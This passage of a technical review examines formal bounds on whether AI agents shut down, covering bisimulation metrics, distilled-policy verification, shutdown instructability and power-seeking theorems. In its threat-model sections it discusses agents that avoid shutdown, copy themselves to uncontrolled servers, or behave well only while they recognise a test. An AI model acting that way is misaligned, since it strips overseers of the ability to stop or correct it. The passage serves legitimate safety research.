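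Distances learned by a network have no such guarantee. A small training error means the distances nearly satisfy the equation on average over the sampled pairs, but an upper bound has to hold for every pair. Calo and colleagues (2025) note that learned approximations lack the theoretical guarantees of the original metrics.

In 2021, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong studied an extreme failure in which the learned distances collapse. If the agent has not found any reward, all observed reward differences are zero, so an encoder that gives every observation the same list satisfies the training equation perfectly. The agent can no longer tell observations apart, which makes it harder to find the rewards that would separate them. In the running example, this could happen to an agent that has only ever waited, and "pending" and "off" would look identical to it. A collapsed distance is also the worst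 error for a safety argument, because it makes every change look harmless.

Their method keeps the lists within a fixed size, using known limits on the distance. It also adds rewards for exploration and trains the encoder to infer which action the agent took between two observations. Learning to infer the action encourages the encoder to distinguish observations even when there are no rewards.

Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, tested whether learned distances help agents ignore distractions. They compared five methods, including MICo and a version of Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong's method without the two additions, on simulated control tasks. Two baselines did not learn a distance: SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and DeepMDP, which also trains the encoder to predict rewards and its own next output.

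The comparison covered 370 combinations of task and distraction. In 230 of them, the agent received numerical readings with added noise, and in 30 of these the experimenters also used a random projection to mix the readings with the noise. The other 140 used images with distracting backgrounds, and 56 of these tested the agent on backgrounds outside its training conditions. The researchers measured the agents' rewards and how well each encoder filtered out the distractions.

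No method was best on every task. SimSR earned the highest reward on tasks with noisy readings, and RAP did best on images. Both baselines performed surprisingly well. Grayscale background videos, a common test in earlier work, added little difficulty, but random projections and Gaussian noise in the images remained hard.

Further tests suggested that much of the benefit came from other parts of the methods. SimSR handled noisy readings well largely because it predicted the encoder's next output and rescaled the lists to a standard length. When the researchers trained the encoder on the distance alone, learning the distance made only a marginal difference to how well it filtered out distractions. A high reward on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned the distance accurately.

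## Bounds for one fixed policy instead of all near-optimal ones

The stopping-time theorem is hard to use because it covers every near-optimal policy. The developer has to bound d_H, which takes a lot of compute to calculate, and show that the agent is near-optimal, which Gunter and colleagues expect to be extremely difficult outside very constrained settings. Their second result, Theorem 6.5, is for a developer who has one specific policy and can run it. It doesn't require near-optimality or a reward function, and it replaces the bisimulation metric with a simpler distance.

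### A language model as a policy

The agent in this theorem can be a language model. Its actions are the tokens (pieces of text) it can emit, and its policy is the probability it gives to each token. A state consists of an embedding (the list of numbers that represents the input at one of the network's layers) and side information about the world that the model doesn't receive. The transition probabilities describe which input arrives after each token.

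The token probabilities depend only on the embedding, so the policy is also defined for inputs that never came up in testing. If a user in deployment words a question slightly differently, the embeddings of the question and the text that follows move a little, and the network already has an output for them.

Safety is now the probability q that the agent ever reaches the safe set, given a distribution of starting states. This definition suits language models, which give nearly every token at least a tiny probability, so shutdown is rarely certain. A developer can estimate q by running the agent many times. If 3,000 independent runs all end in shutdown, q is at least 0.999 with 95% confidence. A cautious developer would count a run as a failure if it is still going when the test ends.

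### The distance and the bound

The theorem compares two MDPs with the same states and actions. The distance between them is

D = ½ · |S| · b · (total movement of the embeddings) + (total change in the transition table)

The total movement is the sum of the distances that the states' embeddings move. The number b limits the policy's gradient, so if an embedding moves a short distance x, the absolute changes in the token probabilities add up to at most b · x. Because probabilities sum to 1, the increases make up half of that total, and the probability of moving to any one state can rise by at most this half, which gives the factor ½. The proof allows for such a change at every possible next state, which introduces |S|, the number of states. The last term is the sum of the absolute changes in P(s′ | s, a) over all states, actions and next states.

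For small enough changes, the theorem says that q falls by at most B · D, where

B = (1 − λ)^(−1) · (1 + (1 − λ)^(−1)) · |S_safe|

Here |S_safe| is the number of safe states, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities among the unsafe states from which the agent can still reach safety. If there is only one such state, λ is the probability of staying in it for another step.

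The bound is local, because it holds only when D is below a limit that depends on the original MDP, and the theorem doesn't give the limit's size. It is also one-sided, because no bound of this kind can limit how fast q rises. A tiny new chance of shutdown at every step can raise q from 0 to 1, as with the random shutdowns.

Unlike the stopping-time theorem, this one needs no isolation condition. Redirecting "work" from T to the playing-dead state changes the transition table by 2, the most that one action in one state can contribute. The drawback, as with any entry-by-entry comparison, is that someone must match the states in advance.

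The bound can be very loose. With λ = 0.99 and one safe state, B is 100 × 101 = 10,100. A total change of 0.0001 then allows q to fall by 1.01, so the bound guarantees nothing. In the running example, an agent that works half the time has λ = 0.5 and B = 6. The slip changes two entries of the table by 0.05 each, so D = 0.1 and the bound allows q to fall by 0.6. But q does not actually fall, because an agent that slips is still certain to switch off eventually.

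### Where the proof goes wrong

The proof writes q as a sum over the step on which the agent enters the safe set. The terms contain powers of the transition matrix P, and the paper expands (P + δP)^t with the binomial theorem, keeping P^t + t · P^(t−1) · δP. This expansion is not valid for matrices in general, because the order of multiplication matters. The change can take effect on any of the t steps, so δP can have factors of P on both sides.

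A chain of three states shows the effect. The agent moves from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 to "off". If one of these moves fails with probability ε, and failure leaves the agent stuck forever, q falls by ε no matter which move it is. But the paper's expansion gives a fall of 0 for the first move, 2ε for the second and ε for the third.

The next step bounds the matrix (1 − P)^(−1) by its largest eigenvalue, (1 − λ)^(−1). But the entries of a matrix can be much larger than its eigenvalues, and the same is true of its powers. If we lengthen the chain to 100 states, the agent still never returns to a state it has left, so λ = 0 and B = 2. For a failure on the 99th move, the expansion gives a fall of 99ε. If there is only one action, D is 2ε and the bound is 4ε. The true fall of ε is within this bound, but the paper derives the bound from the expansion, whose value of 99ε exceeds it.

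### A bound from expected visits

A different argument avoids both steps and gives a stronger result. Let q′(s) be the chance of reaching safety from state s in the new MDP. We follow the agent in the old MDP and track q′ at its current state.

If the agent moved according to the new transition probabilities, the average of q′ would stay the same from one step to the next. Under the old probabilities it can rise, but by no more than the total variation distance between the two next-state distributions, because q′ always lies between 0 and 1. Eventually the agent enters the safe set, where q′ is 1, or a state from which the old MDP has no route to safety, where q′ is at least 0. The final average of q′ is therefore at least q, the old chance of reaching safety. Its initial average is the new chance, which we can simply call q′. Adding up the rises gives

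q − q′ ≤ Σ n(s) · TV(s)

where n(s) is the mean number of visits to s in the old MDP and TV(s) is the total variation distance between the old and new next-state distributions when the agent follows its policy. The sum runs over the unsafe states from which the old MDP allowed the agent to reach safety.

The agent visits each such state at most 1/(1 − λ) times on average. If it starts in s, the mean number of visits to s is the sum of its chances of being there after 0, 1, 2, … steps. The chance after k steps is a diagonal entry of P^k. In a matrix without negative entries, no diagonal entry exceeds the largest eigenvalue, which for P^k is λ^k. The sum is therefore at most 1 + λ + λ² + … = 1/(1 − λ), and starting in another state can't increase the mean number of visits to s. Total variation is half the sum of absolute changes, so q falls by at most 1/(2(1 − λ)) per unit of total absolute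 change in the transition matrix.

At λ = 0.99 this factor is 50 instead of 10,100. A total change of 0.0001 therefore lowers q by at most 0.005, and the guarantee becomes vacuous only when the total change reaches 0.02. This factor cannot be made smaller. Suppose an agent has a single running state and a 1% chance of switching off at each step. Moving that 1% to "stay running" is a total change of 0.02, and it means the agent never switches off.

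This bound holds for changes of any size, and B is always at least four times as large as the new factor. The inequality in Theorem 6.5 therefore holds without its restriction to small changes, as long as b limits the gradient everywhere between the old and new embeddings. The factor |S_safe| is also unnecessary. Listing "off" as 1,000 separate states would multiply B by 1,000 without changing what the agent does.

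The starting distribution may also change between testing and deployment. Gunter and colleagues claim that q then changes by at most the Euclidean length of the change in the starting probabilities. Suppose the agent always shuts down after 100 safe queries and never after 100 unsafe ones. If 0.1 of the probability shifts evenly from the safe queries to the unsafe ones, q falls by 0.1, but the Euclidean length is only 0.014, so the claimed bound fails. The total variation distance, which is 0.1 here, is a valid bound.

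### Large state spaces and steep gradients

For a language model, the factor |S| in D is fatal. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ different texts of just ten tokens. This factor isn't needed either, because a shift in the token probabilities can't move more probability between next states than it moves between tokens. For each state,

TV(s) ≤ TV(π(s), π′(s)) + Σ π(a | s) · TV(P(s, a), P′(s, a))

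where π′(s) gives the token probabilities at the state's new embedding and the sum runs over all tokens. The last term is an average over tokens, whereas D adds up the changes for every token. If the response to each of 50,000 tokens changes by a total of 0.00001, D rises by 0.5, but the average change is still 0.00001.

Gunter and colleagues argue that nobody has to consider every state explicitly. A developer can run the model in a sandbox, measure how often and how quickly it shuts down, and combine this with the largest gradient of the policy. Those measurements aren't enough to compute D, which sums changes over all states. They come closer to what the bound from visits requires, which is the total change in the states the agent passes through, averaged over test runs. If a run takes 200 steps on average and TV(s) is at most 0.0001 in each state, q falls by at most 0.02. The developer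 still has to find out how much each visited state changes in deployment.

A steep gradient can also make the bound useless. Suppose moving an embedding by 0.01 lowers the probability of one of two tokens from 90% to 10%, along the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve. Then b is about 220. With 1,000 states, λ = 0.99 and one safe state, moving a single embedding by one millionth contributes 0.11 to D, and B · D is about 1,100. The bound from visits, by contrast, limits the fall to 0.011. Sampling at a lower temperature makes the curve steeper, and a model that always emits the likeliest token can switch tokens abruptly, in which case no finite b exists.

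Gunter and colleagues say that the network's specification is enough to compute the largest gradient efficiently, though they accept that this gradient may be too large to be useful. Backpropagation, the standard method for training networks, computes the gradient at any single input with little compute, but finding the maximum over a whole region of inputs is much harder. A developer with samples of the deployment inputs can avoid computing the gradient by running the network on both versions of an input and comparing the token probabilities.

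More capable models are better at distinguishing test inputs from deployment inputs, so their embeddings of the two may be further apart. Gunter and colleagues raise this as a limitation, but note that developers can at least measure the separation.

They also suggest studying how much safety can change when developers fine-tune a model while limiting its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original. The bound from visits already covers this case, because π′ can be any policy. A divergence of at most k in each state limits the total variation distance to √(k/2). For k = 0.01 this is 0.07 per token, so over 100 tokens the bound is 7 and guarantees nothing. For k = 0.000001 the bound over 100 tokens is 0.07.

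### Verifying a policy in a smaller model

Bisimulation can also give bounds for one fixed policy. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) start with a trained policy for an environment with continuous states and unknown transition probabilities. They train a neural network to build a small MDP that approximates the environment, together with a simplified, or "distilled", copy of the policy. Each real state maps to one state of the small model. Standard software can then calculate the probability of a failure in the model, and a bisimulation bound limits how far that probability can be from the true value.

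Their distance compares states under the distilled policy only, so it has no maximum over actions. One version uses labels such as "failed", which work like the safety labels introduced earlier. The bound depends on the transition loss L. This is the average total variation distance between the model's prediction of its next state and the distribution that the real environment produces, taken over the states that the distilled policy visits there. The average distance between a real state and its counterpart in the model is at most

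γL / (1 − γ)

The same limit applies to the average error in a discounted probability of failure. If we run the model alongside the environment, the two runs separate on each step with an average probability of at most L, and after they separate their outcomes may differ by as much as 1. Discounting gives γL + γ²L + … = γL/(1 − γ), which is the limit. The factor 1/(1 − γ) replaces the number of visits used earlier.

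Estimating L takes little data. With the settings in the 2021 experiments, an error of at most 0.01 with 99.5% confidence requires about 33,400 samples, however many states there are. This count assumes independent samples, and consecutive steps of one run usually provide less information. The samples estimate an upper limit on L, which can be much higher than L itself. If the real environment moves to either of two model states with equal probability and the model predicts exactly that, L is zero, but the estimate is 0.5.

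The guarantee holds only on average, and it covers the distilled policy, not the original one. It also assumes that the process keeps returning to all its states, as it does when every episode ends with a reset. Without resets, an agent that shuts down for good spends almost all its time in "off". The average would then measure the model's accuracy in "off", not in the steps before shutdown.

*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) improved the training. The earlier method represented each model state as a string of bits and predicted the bits independently. In the paper's example, a process should reach the goal with probability ½ and an unsafe state otherwise, but predicting the bits independently gives the goal state itself a probability of only 3/16 and puts a quarter of the probability on states that are both "goal" and "unsafe". The new method predicts each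 bit from the ones before it and trains directly on the losses in the bound. It distilled policies up to ten times faster, and the distilled policies collected about as much reward as the originals.

Delgrange and colleagues then calculated discounted failure probabilities for five standard control tasks with γ = 0.99. The last column shows the results of applying the formula above to their estimated upper limits on L.

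| Task | States in the model | Failure | Probability in the model | Limit on L | Error allowed by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | unsafe position or angle | 0.032 | 0.40 | 40 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | goal not reached | 0 | 0.38 | 38 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | goal not reached | 0.002 | 0.65 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | unsafe position or angle | 0.070 | 0.13 | 13 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | does not reach and stay in a safe region | 0.035 | 0.54 | 53 |

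Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing for any of these tasks. The calculations are exact for the small models, but the evidence for trusting them in the real environments is how well the distilled policies performed there. The probabilities are also discounted, so a failure at step 200 counts as only 0.13 of a failure. They apply to the initial state, while the bound applies to an average over all visited states. If episodes last 200 steps and the initial state occurs once in each, the error at that state could be 200 times the average.

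At γ = 0.99, the bound is below 1 only if the estimate of L is below about 0.0101. Even a perfect model can give a higher estimate. If each step has one outcome with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.01, and the model predicts both probabilities correctly, the estimate is 0.0198 and the bound is 1.96.

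## What the argument assumes about the agent and about safety

Even with its proof repaired, the stopping-time theorem describes a mathematical model. It applies to a real agent only if the agent is near-optimal for the reward in that model, and it establishes the agent's safety only if reaching the safe set is what the developer means by safety.

### A known reward and a learned goal

The theorem requires a reward function that somebody can write down and an agent that is near-optimal for it. Gunter and colleagues think this may be achievable in games such as chess but is extremely unlikely for real-world goals.

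An agent may also learn a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, illustrate this with CoinRun, a video game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers put it somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal that fitted its training equally well.

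In the running example, good behaviour in training is weak evidence of the agent's goal. Suppose a trained agent always works immediately, and the developer assumes that it values working at 1 and waiting at 0. An agent that valued each step of waiting at 0.099 would behave the same way, because waiting forever would be worth 0.99 and working is worth 1. Every 0.1-optimal agent with the first goal soon shuts down, but with the second goal, an agent that never shuts down loses only 0.01 and is still 0.1-optimal. If each step of waiting became worth 0.101 in deployment, the optimal agent would wait forever. The distance for this change is 0.002, less than half the distance for the slip.

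Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't avoid this problem, but reply that the theorem works for any known objective that encourages shutdown, including one that does not reflect human values. An agent that discounts the future heavily might have such an objective. A developer who knew that the agent valued waiting at 0.099 could put this value into the model and see that the agent was unsafe.

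### Fitting memory and uncertainty into a finite model

The theorem also assumes a finite number of states and a fixed policy. Many agents see only part of their environment, and future ones may keep learning after deployment. Gunter and colleagues handle both cases by including more information in the state.

As in the running example, they include the agent's memory in the state, so a learning agent's policy is again a fixed rule. Their example is an agent that adjusts n 16-bit neurons during deployment. They count 16ⁿ possible memories, but the correct number is 2^(16n), because each 16-bit neuron can take 65,536 values. For ten neurons, this gives about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ copies of every state, while their formula gives 1.1 × 10¹².

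Most of these memories may never occur, but this helps mainly in short runs. If each step brings one of ten possible experiences, up to 10ᵗ different memories can arise after t steps, and by step 49 that limit exceeds the total number of memories.

These copies need not make the distance harder to compute. If the environment responds only to the agent's actions, two states that differ only in the agent's memory are bisimilar, so we can merge them. But a learning agent may act differently in the two states, as in the six-copy MDP that revealed the gap in the proof's merging step. For a learning agent, the proof therefore needs the repair to that step, and N must cover policies with memory.

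If the agent can't observe its state, we can use its beliefs as the states. A belief gives a probability for each state the agent might be in. Beliefs vary continuously, so we have to round them to keep the model finite. If we round to whole percentages, there are 101 possible beliefs about two hidden states, 4.6 million about five and 4.3 trillion about ten. Rounding also changes the model slightly, and this counts towards the small change that the theorem tolerates.

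The agent may also be unsure how the environment works, such as whether a transition has probability 0.5 or 0.6. Gunter and colleagues suggest including a near-copy of the whole MDP for each possibility, so that the agent is instead unsure which copy it is in. With 20 uncertain probabilities and ten candidate values for each, this takes 10²⁰ copies. The true MDP also has to be one of them. Gunter and colleagues call the growth in states unfortunate, but note that simple models often describe real processes fairly well.

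### Eventual shutdown and shutdown on request

The expected stopping time measures only when an agent stops, not what it does before then. An agent could refuse several requests to shut down, or cause serious harm on its first step, and still stop within N steps on average. Gunter and colleagues list both possibilities as caveats and describe their definition of safety as very narrow.

They suggest that a modeller can tighten the definition by choosing a stricter safe set, such as the states in which the agent shut down within five minutes of deployment. But the bound on the stopping time has to hold from every starting state. An agent still running after five minutes can no longer reach this safe set, so any model that includes such a state violates the bound. The same problem arises if the safe set excludes states in which the agent has ever created a subagent. To use such conditions, we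 would need a version of the theorem for a restricted set of starting states.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a different property, shutdown instructability. In their model, the AI system makes a first decision, a human decides whether to request shutdown, and the system then makes a second decision. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It could manipulate the user into staying, or open a new window after the user tries to leave. A shutdown-instructable system meets three conditions:

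- **Obedience:** if the human requests shutdown, for whatever reason, the system and any subagents shut down with probability 1.
- **Vigilance:** the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, they can expect a worse outcome if the system continues than if it shuts down.
- **Caution:** the expected utility of shutting the system down, for the human, is at least zero, where zero is a neutral outcome.

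Together, these conditions guarantee that the human's expected utility is at least zero. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutdown, a vigilant human requests shutdown and the system obeys. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. The human's expected utility is therefore at least as high as if the system always shut down, which is at least zero by the caution condition.

Gunter and colleagues say that their definition requires neither obedience nor vigilance, so a chatbot that manipulates its user for a while and then switches off can meet it. They describe shutdown instructability as a stronger property, but neither property implies the other. A system that helps its user and never receives a shutdown request can run forever and still be shutdown-instructable.

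They add that their definition can satisfy the third condition, which they paraphrase as "It is never harmful to shut down", if the safe set contains only harmless shutdowns. Carey and Everitt's condition concerns the average outcome, so it allows some harmful shutdowns. It also covers shutdowns that never take place. For example, if an agent runs an electricity network and safely hands back control every evening, all its runs end harmlessly, but switching it off at noon might cause a blackout. Carey and Everitt included caution to rule out systems that avoid shutdown by making themselves indispensable.

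### What a stability result for shutdown on request would need

Gunter and colleagues suggest extending their results to shutdown instructability. Each of its three conditions would require changing the distance, the definition or both.

An agent can obey a shutdown request only if the request is part of the state. But "pending, shutdown requested" and "pending, no request" may have the same rewards and transitions. The bisimulation metric would then put them at distance zero, and merging them would lose the request. A label, like the safety label described earlier, would keep them apart. The reward must also depend on the request, because otherwise a near-optimal agent has no reason to respond to it. Causal indifference, one method that Carey and Everitt analyse, penalises the agent for continuing after a request and stops it from counting its own influence on whether the request comes.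 They prove that this gives a shutdown-instructable policy if obedience is possible and the penalised agent is cautious and keeps the human vigilant.

Obedience with probability exactly 1 is not stable either. If a change like the slip makes 5% of shutdown requests fail, the agent no longer counts as obedient, so a stability result would have to allow a small failure probability δ.

Vigilance depends on the human's utility, but the bisimulation metric uses the agent's reward. Two MDPs can therefore be at distance zero even if the same action helps the human in one and harms them in the other. The distance has to include differences in the human's utility, and the model has to describe how the human decides. Vigilance also has a sharp threshold. If continuing is 0.001 better than shutdown, a change of 0.002 can make it 0.001 worse, and a human who still doesn't request shutdown is no longer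 vigilant. To avoid this, the definition could let the human overlook losses of up to η.

Caution is easier to preserve because the expected utility of immediate shutdown is the value of a single fixed policy, and the simulation lemma bounds how much that value can change when the Markov decision process changes slightly.

With these allowances, most of Carey and Everitt's guarantee still holds. Suppose the expected utility of shutdown is at least −κ, and continuing is never more than G worse than shutdown. By the same argument as before, the human's expected utility is at least −(κ + η + δG). If κ and η are 0.01, δ is 0.001 and G is 10, this bound is −0.03.

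The human's true utility function remains an obstacle because developers don't have access to it. Carey and Everitt point out that if developers did, they could build a system that maximised it, and instructions would be much less useful. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits to help the human stay vigilant, or favouring actions with small or reversible effects to be cautious.

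### Agents that recognise a test

Gunter and colleagues expect more capable models to be better at telling tests from deployment, but they report no measurements. How much this matters depends on the theorem.

The stopping-time theorem covers every near-optimal policy in the deployment MDP, including those of an agent that knows it is no longer being tested. Recognising the test is a problem only because it weakens the evidence that the agent will be near-optimal after deployment. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that an agent with misaligned goals would behave well while it expected humans to penalise bad behaviour, and would seek power more openly once it noticed that training had ended. The argument is speculative, but if it is right, such an agent could pass every test and still not be near-optimal in deployment, so the theorem would not apply to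 it. Measuring the distance between the two MDPs would not reveal this, because a cue that affects neither rewards nor transitions adds nothing to that distance.

For a fixed policy, such as a language model, a test proves less the more easily its inputs can be told apart from deployment inputs. If testing and deployment differ only in the first input, the probability of shutdown can differ by at most TV, the total variation distance between the two distributions of that input. The best possible judge, shown one input that is equally likely to come from either distribution, guesses its source correctly with probability (1 + TV)/2. If this judge is right 55% of the time, the probability of shutdown can be at most 0.1 lower in deployment than in testing. If it is right 90% of the time, the probability can be up to 0.8 lower.

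The model's own accuracy at recognising tests gives only a lower bound on TV, because the best judge may be more accurate. If the model recognises tests 75% of the time, TV must be at least 0.5, but a score of 55% does not show that TV is as low as 0.1. A model might recognise tests no better than chance when asked, but always shut down in tests and never in deployment, in which case its behaviour would distinguish the two perfectly.

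### How common the starting point is

To use the stopping-time theorem, a developer must first find an MDP in which every near-optimal agent shuts down. The bound must hold from every state, so a single state with no route to the safe set disqualifies an MDP, whatever its rewards. An example would be a state in which the agent has copied itself to a server that nobody else controls.

Even if the agent can always shut down, avoiding shutdown may be optimal under most reward functions. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) proves that, in many environments, actions that keep more options open are optimal for most ways of assigning rewards to states. Shutdown leaves only one option, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions in such environments.

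For example, suppose an agent can move freely among nine running states, stay in any of them, or switch off for good. Each of the ten states gives a fixed reward per step, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The optimal agent switches off from every state only if "off" has the highest reward, which happens with probability 10%. For every 0.1-optimal agent to shut down at γ = 0.9, the reward for "off" must exceed the next-highest reward by at least 1/90, which lowers the probability to 8.9%.

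Training does not choose goals completely at random, so Krakovna and Kramar consider only goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training. The agent then enters a new situation, where it can shut down and collect one final reward or go on to states that it can visit repeatedly. If a goal makes shutdown optimal, the final reward must be larger, after discounting, than the reward in any state that the agent could visit more than once. Swapping the two rewards makes it better to continue, and the new goal still fits the training behaviour because neither state occurred in training. With n such states, every goal that makes shutdown optimal has n counterparts that make it better to continue. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90% for n = 9. At γ = 0.9, a state counts towards n if the agent can be sure of reaching it within 22 steps and can then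 stay there.

The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal, that all goals compatible with training are equally likely, and that the agent can't return to any state it saw in training. The last assumption describes a large change in the environment, whereas Gunter and colleagues' theorem covers small ones, so the two results are compatible. An agent might reliably shut down after every small change and still be likely to avoid shutdown in an entirely new situation.

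*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the original result to agents that are not optimal. The extension needs only that changing the agent's parameters, such as its reward function, can redirect it towards different outcomes.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such theorems reveal much about real AI systems. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he is mainly concerned with whether AI could permanently disempower humanity, and objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of that. This objection matters less here, because Gunter and colleagues ask about shutdown itself. His point that the theorems count possible reward functions, while designers choose rewards deliberately, is more relevant. Similarly, someone who meets an old lady could help, insult, mug or murder her, but the fact that most of these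 options are immoral doesn't make a reasonably moral person likely to choose one of them.

Thorstad also asks what would happen if designers replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. Since Dreamland offers so many options, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If agents would do this, designers have an easy way to make them safe. If agents would instead treat Dreamland like an ordinary "off" state, counting states is a poor way to predict their behaviour.

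If every state in Dreamland gives zero reward, they are all bisimilar to a single "off" state with zero reward, so replacing that state with Dreamland is a change of distance zero. But if we replace "off" in the ten-state example with 91 connected Dreamland states, each with its own random reward, the probability that the agent permanently leaves the running states rises from 10% to 91%. These percentages depend on how the modeller divides up the states and which rewards they treat as equally likely, so they don't measure how often real agents would avoid shutdown.

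In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the case that artificial agents will seek power. He agrees that the existing theorems rely on restrictive assumptions, and proves more general results for agents that maximise expected utility. If one choice leaves open every option that a second does, and possibly more, an agent with random goals is at least as likely to take the first as the second. But he also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of choices and still predict what such agents will tend to do.

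His proof compares two kinds of power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The first choice lets the agent rule out any one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers the first choice, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it 1/4 instead of 1/9. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we can't predict the choice.

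Tarsney concludes that the tendency to seek power is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining almost complete control, and less so in a world where power is widely shared and gaining it requires sacrifices. He does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) maintains that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish a tendency strong enough to support the argument that power-seeking AI poses an existential risk.

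Tarsney's result also helps explain why the agent in the running example shuts down. An agent that stays on and can switch off later has every option of one that switches off now only if delay doesn't reduce the value of those options. In the example, discounting reduces it.

Developers can make shutdown even more attractive. Gunter and colleagues describe an agent, studied by Martin, Everitt and Hutter in 2016, that receives a negative reward at every step until it shuts down. If it knows its environment, it shuts down as soon as it can, so it is fairly safe but does no useful work. To build a more useful agent, developers need a task that ends, a reward for ending it, and evidence that the agent has learned to pursue that reward.
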